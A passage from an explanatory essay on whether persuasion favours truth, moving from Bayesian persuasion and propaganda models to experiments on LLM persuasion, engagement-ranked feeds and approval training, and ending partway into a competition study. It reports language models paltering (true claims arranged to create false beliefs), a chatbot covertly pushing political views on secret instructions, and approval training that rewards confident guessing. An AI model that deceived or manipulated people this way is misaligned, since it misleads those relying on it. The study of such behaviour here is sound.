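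It works because Bayes's theorem requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the 30 per cent she started with, and they do (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The prosecutor can't make her more suspicious of defendants on average, but he can decide how her suspicion is spread among them. He loses no convictions by clearing 40 people completely, because she would have acquitted them anyway, and clearing them lets him raise her suspicion of the other 60 to 50 per cent, the point where she convicts. If he made her any surer of guilt in the cases where she convicts, the average would allow fewer convictions.

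The judge has learned something, because she is now certain that 40 of the defendants are innocent. The average squared error of her probabilities falls from 0.21 to 0.15. This information might help somebody with a different decision to make, but it doesn't make her verdicts more accurate.

The prosecutor's persuasion counts as truth-sensitive. If we treat each conviction as a belief in guilt, he succeeds with every true charge and only 43 per cent of false ones. But by the earlier formula, the net result is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3/7 = 0, because he has raised his success rate for false charges to exactly the point where the false beliefs cancel out the true ones. He also seems to pass the test for rational persuasion, since he changes the judge's mind only by giving her reasons that she recognises as reasons.

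Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman might tell some customers that a car is wrong for them. This makes him more credible to the rest, ideally just credible enough that they buy. In their model, the seller's best strategy leaves customers no better off on average than they would be without the advice.

Listeners like these don't end up worse off, though, because they could always ignore what they hear. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore think that if real persuasion systematically harms its audience, limited rationality may be part of the explanation. Once the investigation has flagged someone, even a little more evidence from another source would help the judge.

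The example depends much more on the judge knowing which investigation the prosecutor chose than on his duty to report the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcome is the same if he can conceal results, as long as she knows what he investigated and can verify whatever he shows her. Audiences often know much less than the judge does about where their evidence came from.

### A propagandist with genuine results

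In December 1953, after research had linked cigarettes to cancer, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to use science to counter the findings. The committee they set up sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call this approach the Tobacco Strategy. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a model to test whether it could work without any false data.

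They started from Zollman's two-drug model, in which only the scientists who favour drug B, the better one, test it and share their results. Weatherall and colleagues added two kinds of people:

- *Policymakers* run no tests. They hear directly from some of the scientists, and they start out doubtful about B, with an average confidence of 25 per cent.
- A *propagandist* sees every scientist's results. In each round he passes on to the policymakers only the ones in which B happened to do badly.

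Every result the policymakers receive is genuine and comes from an honest scientist, and they update their beliefs on each one using Bayes's theorem. In many settings, the scientists all became more than 99 per cent confident that B was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse. Without the propagandist, the policymakers lagged only slightly behind the scientists.

Suppose treatment B works for 55 per cent of patients, and everyone knows that the rate is either 55 or 45 per cent. Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55/0.45, and each failure divides them by the same amount, so we can score a study as its successes minus its failures. A study of ten patients scores +1 on average, but about 26 per cent of such studies have more failures than successes, and these average about −3.

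If 20 scientists each run one of these studies, the full set scores about +20. A policymaker who hears from ten of the scientists gets +10. The propagandist then sends her the five or so studies that favored the worse drug, which total about −16. She ends the round more confident in that drug, and the same tends to happen in the next round.

### Why small studies help him

The propagandist can only pass on misleading results if scientists produce them, and small studies produce many more than large ones. The figures below are calculated from the model's rules, assuming that every scientist tests B and that it works for 55 per cent of patients. The last column gives the share of scientists a policymaker must hear from directly for the evidence to move her towards the truth on average.

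| Patients in each study | Studies in which B does badly | Share of scientists she must hear from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | Even hearing from all of them is not enough |
| 10 | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 13% | 8% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 1% |

In the first row, someone who hears from every scientist has all the evidence but still goes wrong, because she hears the bad results from both the scientists and the propagandist and counts them twice. Weatherall and colleagues defend this double counting on the grounds that repetition makes evidence more influential in real life. When they removed it, the propagandist was weaker, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern was the same.

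Their simulations also showed that policymakers were harder to mislead when B was much better than A. Adding scientists often made things worse if each policymaker still listened to the same number, because the propagandist had more bad results to choose from. Long scientific debates could also help him. Slower agreement sometimes helped Zollman's scientists, but it gives a propagandist who is winning more time to mislead everyone else.

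He can also pay for his own research and publish only what suits him. Suppose he can afford to test B on 1,000 patients. If he runs one large study, it will almost certainly show that B is better, and he will have nothing he wants to publish. If he treats each patient as a separate study, he can publish about 450 failures and no successes, so that B appears never to work. However, Weatherall and colleagues found that passing on other people's results was often more effective, particularly when there were many scientists and the question was hard. Passing on existing results is also cheaper and less likely to arouse suspicion.

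Sound research can help a propagandist. Scott Alexander imagined a tobacco company that made a film about a man who got cancer from asbestos. The real tobacco industry did something similar when its research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. His finding was correct, but it was useful to companies that wanted people to think about causes of cancer other than smoking.

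The model can't prove that selective sharing delayed action on smoking, since the large number of smokers and the industry's donations to politicians could also have caused the delay. But it gives good reason to think the strategy could have worked without fraud. It also suggests that checking each of a speaker's claims is an unreliable way to judge him, because the propagandist would pass every check.

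### Listeners who know about the selection

The policymakers respond correctly to each result, but they are less rational than the judge in that they ignore how it reached them. They treat the propagandist's five bad studies as if someone had picked them at random, whereas the judge allows for the prosecutor's motives.

Whether they allow for this makes a great difference. Suppose a policymaker who is 25 per cent confident in B hears only from the propagandist. He shows her five studies of ten patients each. Three of the studies had four successes each, and the other two had three each. If she takes them at face value, her confidence falls to 2 per cent.

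Now suppose she knows that scientists ran 20 studies and that the propagandist shares every one in which B does badly. She can infer that B succeeded with at least half the patients in each of the other 15. That would be much more likely if B were better, so her confidence that B is better should rise to about 89 per cent. She correctly concludes that B is probably better, even though he has shown her only evidence against it.

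But she needs to know how many studies there were. If scientists had run only eight, the same five bad results should lower her confidence to about 6 per cent. If she knows that the propagandist is selective, but not how many studies he is leaving out, she can't tell which of these situations she is in.

Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might protect themselves by discounting filtered evidence, or by comparing each source's results with everyone else's to see who looks biased. They are cautious about discounting, because O'Connor and Weatherall had earlier found that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided. Ignoring propagandists is also difficult, since some of them are respected scientists.

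### When silence is bad news

Sometimes listeners don't need to know what a speaker has left out, because they can assume the worst. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who may conceal facts about his product or describe them vaguely, but can't say anything false. If buyers can tell when he is withholding something, they will assume it is very unfavourable, so his best strategy is to disclose everything. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

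For example, suppose firms sell bottled water in five equally common grades of purity, and each firm has a certificate it could show.

1. If no firm shows its certificate, buyers assume an average grade of 3. Firms with grades 4 and 5 do better by showing theirs.
2. Buyers then know that a silent firm has grade 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so firms with grade 3 show their certificates as well.
3. The average for silent firms drops to 1.5, and firms with grade 2 follow.
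4. Only firms with grade 1 have no reason to speak, and everyone knows what their silence means.

This result is appealing because buyers end up fully informed even though the firms care only about sales. But it requires that the firms have the information, that buyers know the firms have it, and that showing it costs little or nothing. If some honest firms had never tested their water, a firm with a bad result could pass for one of them.

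Milgrom points out that the buyer in effect has to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The policymaker who hears about five studies can't do that. Public registers of clinical trials help because researchers must register a trial before enrolling patients, so others can see that it took place even if its results never appear.

In another version of the model, the salesman has many facts to report but the buyer has time to absorb only a few, so he reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the other facts are no better than the worst one he mentioned. She isn't fooled, but if he mentions three good features, she can't tell whether the many others are mediocre or terrible.

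### Rival persuaders

In court, the defendant has a lawyer too, so the judge's scepticism isn't the only safeguard. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) adds a defence attorney to the prosecutor example. On his own, the defence attorney would investigate nothing, because the judge acquits by default. But if both lawyers can order investigations, the only stable outcome is that the judge learns the whole truth.

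This happens because each lawyer can add information but cannot remove any. Suppose the prosecutor runs the investigation that suits him best and leaves the judge 50 per cent sure that a defendant is guilty. The judge would then convict, so the defence attorney can only gain from another test. If the judge is 20 per cent sure, she would acquit, so the prosecutor can only gain from another test. At every level of confidence between 0 and 100 per cent, one of the lawyers wants another test.

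Rivals who share some interests may stop disclosing information sooner. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two firms advertise competing products. Either both products are bad, both are good, or only the second firm's is good. Consumers learn for certain whether the second firm's product is better than the first's, because the firms disagree about whether consumers should know this. But when the products are of equal quality, consumers may not learn whether both are good or both are bad, since each firm would like them to think well of both. The tobacco companies were in much the same position. They competed for customers, but none would have gained from persuading people that all cigarettes were dangerous.

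More competitors can help. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models people promoting rival proposals, who each reveal more as their number grows, though they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many. Competition can also do harm. Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a case in which two persuaders get stuck revealing something trivial, when they and their listener would all prefer them to reveal something important. Once one of them has revealed the trivial fact, the other can't take it back and gains nothing by adding the important one.

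All this assumes that investigations cost nothing, that both sides can carry out any investigation they like, and that the listener can process everything she hears without effort. The last assumption matters most for public debate, because it means that nobody can drown anyone else out. In practice, a rich company may be able to drown out a few volunteers.

Competition is also less dependable when listeners don't think about speakers' motives. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between sources is not generally enough for an unsophisticated decision-maker, though a sophisticated, well-informed one may not need it. The policymakers in the drug model are unsophisticated in this sense, but in their case a second propagandist who passed on every result favourable to B would be enough. Together the two propagandists would report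 everything except the ties, so the total score would return to +20.

A journalist who tries to be fair can also slow her audience's progress towards the truth. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine in practice required American broadcasters to give opposing views roughly equal time, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used it to get its preferred science on air. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who was the policymakers' only source and who reported one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but never faster than if she had picked two results at random, and often much more slowly. With studies of ten patients, a balanced pair scores about +0.5 on average and a random pair scores +2, because giving each side one result hides the fact that one side has about twice as many.

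## Do AI systems that persuade well persuade better for truth than for falsehood?

The prosecutor, the propagandist and the water firms exist only in models. To measure whether a real persuader is truth-sensitive, we would want them to argue for true and false claims equally often, and few people would agree to do that. The test is much easier with AI systems, because researchers can randomly assign a chatbot a side to argue, let it talk to thousands of people, and check its claims.

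There is good evidence that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Whether the models persuade better when their claims are true seems to depend on what listeners already know and on whether anyone has told the models to be accurate.

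### A quiz with right and wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to influence their answers over chat. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right one or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker gave the answer they were arguing for.

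Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those with a partner knew that it might be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help. Those who chatted with Claude gave the answer it argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for those who chatted with a human. Liu and colleagues then ran a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the quiz's forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories.

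| Persuader | Correct answers when working alone | When the persuader argued for the right answer | When the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude helped people more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and misled them more when it argued for the wrong one. Since the persuaders argued for each about half the time, the two effects largely cancel out. People who chatted with Claude were right about 69 per cent of the time, and people who chatted with a human about 70 per cent. Neither group did better than people working alone. People who chatted with DeepSeek did worse than people working alone, with about 71 per cent right compared with 75 per cent.

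The AI systems' losses were bigger than their gains, but deceptive persuaders also had more answers to change. People working alone got only about 30 answers in every hundred wrong, so a truthful persuader had 30 mistakes to correct, while a deceptive one had 70 right answers to spoil. On balance, Claude corrected 12 of the 30 mistakes (41 per cent) and spoiled 15 of the 70 right answers (22 per cent). The same calculation gives 26 and 11 per cent for the human persuaders, and 34 and 23 per cent for DeepSeek. By this measure, all of them were truth-sensitive.

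The quiz takers themselves probably account for much of this. People who know the answer have more reason to resist a confident partner than people who are guessing. Compared with the human persuaders, Claude corrected about 1.6 times as many mistakes and caused about 1.9 times as many. So its extra persuasiveness didn't favour the truth, although the difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

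The quiz takers also became harder to mislead over the ten questions because they learned when to doubt Claude. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point of that lead with each question. Its success fell when it argued for wrong answers but hardly changed when it argued for right ones, so its persuasion became more truth-sensitive. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. After that, they went along with Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

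A quiz makes this kind of learning unusually easy, because people already know many of the answers and can catch a partner who gets one wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that the stakes were also low and few people were personally attached to the answers. They didn't check whether the effects lasted. The comparison with human persuaders is weaker for DeepSeek than for Claude, because the follow-up had no human persuaders of its own.

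### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, studied claims that people find harder to check. They ran three preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. Across the three, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as one about the assassination of John F. Kennedy or the origins of COVID-19, and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75.

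Each person then had a conversation with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, which argued either for the theory or against it. The three experiments used the same procedure but different versions of the model:

1. The first, with 1,092 people, used a "jailbroken" version, which researchers had trained further to remove nearly all its safeguards.
2. The second, with 814 people, used the standard version.
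3. The third, with 818 people, used the standard version with an added instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments".

Another AI system, which could search the web, rated the accuracy of the model's factual claims from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Average accuracy when arguing for | Average accuracy when arguing against |
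|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about equally good at persuading people in either direction, which makes it close to what Scott Alexander called a symmetric weapon. The small differences between the two directions could easily be due to chance. One person's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after a conversation with the jailbroken version.

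With OpenAI's safeguards in place, the standard version argued for a conspiracy theory as readily as the jailbroken one, and its effect on belief wasn't significantly smaller.

The truth had an advantage in producing large changes of belief, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard GPT-4o argue against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard it argue for their theory. Arguments for a theory persuaded many people that there might be something in it, but less often produced such large changes. Costello and colleagues noticed this pattern only after the experiment, so it needs further testing.

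Listeners didn't prefer the more accurate arguments. In the first experiment, people rated the strength of arguments for a theory at 4.11 out of 5 on average, and arguments against one at 3.84. They also said they learned more new information from the AI that argued for the theory, and found it more collaborative. One possible reason is that everyone had picked a theory they found somewhat plausible, so the AI that supported it was partly agreeing with them.

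The new beliefs were easy to correct, at least immediately. After arguing for a theory, the researchers' AI told people which of its claims had been false. In the first experiment, this reduced belief in the theory by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below its original level. But these people had also just read a notice saying that the AI might have misled them. Someone who talks to a persuasive chatbot in ordinary life will usually get no such notice, and may hear a correction weeks later or not at all.

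The experiments also use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for false claims. Most of the theories were probably false, but people chose their own, and some conspiracies have been real. If a few of the theories were true or partly true, the comparison between truth and falsehood is slightly less accurate.

### What an instruction to be accurate changed

The third experiment is the best evidence that an AI system can persuade better for truth than for falsehood. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, it remained about as persuasive against conspiracy theories, but its success at arguing for them fell by more than half.

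This happened in two ways. First, in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't really do so. It often started out supporting the theory, presented accurate facts, and ended up arguing against it. These conversations reduced belief by about 14 points on average. Second, GPT-4o was less convincing when it did argue for the theory. The averages imply that these conversations raised belief by about 8 points, less than both the 11.9 points in the second experiment and the 11.2 points by which arguing against a theory reduced belief. So nearly half of the improvement came from the conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory as instructed.

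Still, 8 points is a lot for a persuader whose claims scored about 90 out of 100 for accuracy. Costello and colleagues think that GPT-4o was "paltering", or using true statements to give a false impression. It could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. For instance, a chatbot arguing that the government secretly sprays chemicals could describe real experiments in changing the weather. The tobacco propagandist misled people in much the same way, by passing on only genuine results.

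The earlier experiments also contain signs of paltering. When the jailbroken version argued for a theory, belief rose by 13.4 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, about the same as the overall average, so its success did not depend on false claims.

### Training and prompting for persuasion

An instruction to be accurate limits how an AI system can persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what happens when people instead try to make a system as persuasive as possible. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers then compared their opinions, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

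Political opinions are often not simply true or false, so these experiments can't show whether the models were more persuasive when arguing for true conclusions. The researchers did check the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made, using an AI system whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate.

They tried several ways of making the models more persuasive:

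| Change | Effect on persuasion (percentage points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Using a second model to choose the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
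| Training the model on about 9,000 successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to make up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The second model in the table was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. With this help, a small open-source model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Other methods had smaller effects. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added only about 0.4 points, and training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.

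The first three changes in the table made the models more persuasive and less accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information (the last row), it made more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. This is evidence against the idea that false claims are more persuasive than true ones.

Their explanation is that persuasive conversations contain more information of every kind. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 factual claims per conversation, up from under 10. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong, so the inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of persuasion than a cause of it.

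The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by about 16 points, compared with 9 for an average setting. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation instead of about 6, and 30 per cent of them would be inaccurate instead of 16 per cent. A listener would therefore hear roughly 15 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 accurate claims and 1 inaccurate one in an average conversation. Whether she ends up better informed depends largely on whether she can tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

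### Debaters, canvassers and the number of claims

Listeners apparently can't tell, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). This later study mainly tested whether AI systems could beat expert human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

The first three of its four experiments were about UK political issues. The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points and beat every group of human persuaders:

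- 132 ordinary members of the public, who shifted opinion by 4.7 points.
- 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, who managed 7.2 points.
- 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them, who managed 6.9 points.
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who managed 8.3 points.

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their score rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant and they still lost to the AI.

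Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed closed the gap, making it exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Without the limit, the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limit also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

This fits the 2025 finding that persuasion depends on the amount of information. It fits less well with the suggestion by Liu and colleagues that Claude had an advantage partly because it used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely". In the later experiments, the AI systems outperformed people even though they used fewer such words.

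Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent. With so few groups, that difference would be weak evidence by itself, but the individual conversations gave similar results. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same relationship with persuasion, and listeners were about as likely to feel they had learned a lot from either. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

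So nothing here suggests that listeners penalised inaccuracy. The quiz takers were better at spotting bad advice, but they had the advantage of often knowing the answer. People discussing immigration or taxes with a chatbot that makes 37 claims in about 15 minutes can't check many of them. These findings are correlations, however, because the researchers didn't randomly assign some conversations to contain more false claims. Accuracy also varied a good deal between models.

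In the fourth experiment, the AI also raised more money than canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity Save the Children. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity after talking to either the AI or a canvasser. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more.

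Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, four and a half months after the first. Hackenburg and colleagues note that everyone communicated by text with a stranger, and that the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared material. A trusted friend or an experienced salesperson talking face to face might have done better.

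### Persuading without understanding

An AI system may be able to win an argument without understanding it, as Gorgias's orator beats the doctor without knowing any medicine. De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, held informal debates between people and language models, then tested how well the models understood the debates. The models swayed their opponents and the audience, but couldn't show that they understood the structure of the arguments, such as how good an argument was or whether any premises supported it. People who knew or suspected they were dealing with an AI were more critical of what it said.

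The first version of this paper appeared in July 2025, and AI systems have improved a lot since, so newer models might pass the same tests. However, more recent evidence suggests that sounding persuasive and arguing well are different abilities. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected 192 debates between people and language models on a UK political topic. It ranked 22 debaters in two ways, first by asking members of the public to compare them, and then by using a formal theory of argument to work out who had logically won. The language models ranked highest with the public but did much worse on the formal test, where people could still compete with them. The gap widened when the models could look up information or work together.

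Neither test measures truth, and a speaker who can't analyse arguments may still be repeating something true. But catching paltering requires the ability that de Wynter and Yuan found missing, which is recognising whether a premise supports a conclusion. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, its claims became much more accurate, so it must already have been able to avoid many of the false ones. It still paltered, making accurate claims that didn't support its conclusion.

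### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Researchers paid the participants in all the conversations described so far, and most knew roughly what they would discuss. In ordinary life, a chatbot would first need an opportunity to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot to find out how much difference this makes, and report the results in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters from three American states, gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

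For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's opinion of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone). It was supposed to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or the economy. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

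The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by about 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage people to talk about economics. But even among people who did get the message, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to mention it weren't more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems much less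 persuasive than a long discussion full of facts.

People who used the secretly instructed chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. A company that pushed harder would have more influence but would probably find it harder to hide what it was doing.

Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, so effects on a more divisive issue might be even smaller. But they kept the chatbot's instructions mild and didn't train it to be persuasive, so a determined company might achieve more. They didn't compare true claims with false ones, so their results give no reason to think that persuasion in everyday use would favour the truth. The results do suggest that hidden attempts at persuasion would usually have much smaller effects than those found in other experiments.

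### When truth has an advantage

Two of the findings about accuracy seem to conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that false claims don't help. But GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to be accurate, so its false claims seem to have helped a lot.

The difference may depend on how many facts support each side. Most political proposals have plenty of facts for and against them, so a chatbot can argue either side without inventing anything. A false conspiracy theory has fewer facts in its favour, so a chatbot that has to stick to facts soon runs out of arguments for it. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments used different models, and the instruction to invent information was a weak test because it made only another 2.5 per cent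 of claims inaccurate.

If the explanation is right, an instruction to be accurate mainly hinders people arguing for something false. We can estimate this effect roughly with the earlier formula for truth-sensitive persuasion, if we treat the conspiracy theories as false and use the average change in belief in place of the success rate. Standard GPT-4o would then have to argue for the true side at least 48 per cent of the time to do more good than harm, compared with 30 per cent when instructed to be accurate.

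But the advantage depends on the instruction, and someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can leave it out. The advantage also wouldn't show up in an ordinary test of persuasiveness that used only true claims. When arguing against conspiracy theories, standard GPT-4o scored 12.9 points without the instruction and 11.2 with it, which is not a significant difference. But it was more than twice as good at getting people to believe them without the instruction as with it.

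## What do systems trained for engagement or approval become good at?

In most of the experiments on persuasive chatbots, researchers told the chatbot what to argue. Most systems that affect what people believe have no such instructions. Instead, a company picks something it can count, such as clicks, minutes watched or user ratings, and selects or trains a system to get more of it. This is called engagement optimisation when the company measures how much people click, watch, reply or return.

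### How a score shapes a system

Social media feeds are the most familiar example. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter's ranking in April 2023 relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In outline, a recommender of this kind works in four steps:

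1. It gathers posts that a user could see.
2. It predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in each way.
3. It combines these predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.
4. It records what the user does, which improves later predictions.

Suppose, for illustration, that a feed has room for one of two posts about a town's reservoir, and the company counts a reply as worth five likes. The first post gives the latest test results. The user has a 5 per cent chance of liking it and a 1 per cent chance of replying, so it scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. The second post angrily accuses the council of hiding the results. It has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.34, and the feed shows that one. Some people may reply to point out that the accusation is false, but their replies raise its score too.

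Developers use people's approval to shape language models in a similar way. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better answer in each of many pairs. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

In another invented example, a model that lacks the information to answer a question admits this half the time and guesses confidently the other half. Users approve of 50 per cent of the admissions and 60 per cent of the guesses. If each round of training makes the model's mix of guesses and admissions match the mix among approved answers, the odds of a guess rise by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 each time. The model guesses 86 per cent of the time after ten rounds and 97 per cent after twenty.

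The accuracy of the guesses affects this calculation only if it affects approval. If users caught enough wrong guesses to push approval of the guesses below 50 per cent, the same training would make the model admit ignorance more often.

O'Keefe's definition of persuasion requires intent. A feed can turn a town against its council without anyone intending it to, so on this definition the feed may influence the town without anyone having persuaded it.

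### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues tested what engagement ranking did to people's Twitter feeds in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and, for comparison, the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about the tweets in random order, without seeing which feed each had come from.

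| Measure | Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
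| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet participants liked its tweets only slightly more overall, and liked its political tweets less. So time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one separates the effect of ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed, but the ranked feed showed more anger than those choices explain.

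Milli and colleagues didn't check whether the tweets were true, so their study can't show whether the ranking left people misinformed. They also measured reactions to individual tweets, and those reactions may not last. They point to large experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups over up to three months. But those experiments couldn't detect whether ranking had changed what people chose to write.

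Building feeds from what people say they want has problems too. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated and built a new feed from the ten that participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the participant's opponents and fewer attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common in both feeds.

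When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without this extra tilt towards the reader's side. They had only twenty tweets per person, so a platform with millions might get different results. A feed that gives people exactly what they ask for could still leave them knowing little about why others disagree with them.

### Competing for an audience

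Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a language model can write new ones to suit its audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes and attention. The title refers to an essay by Scott Alexander in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice things they value.

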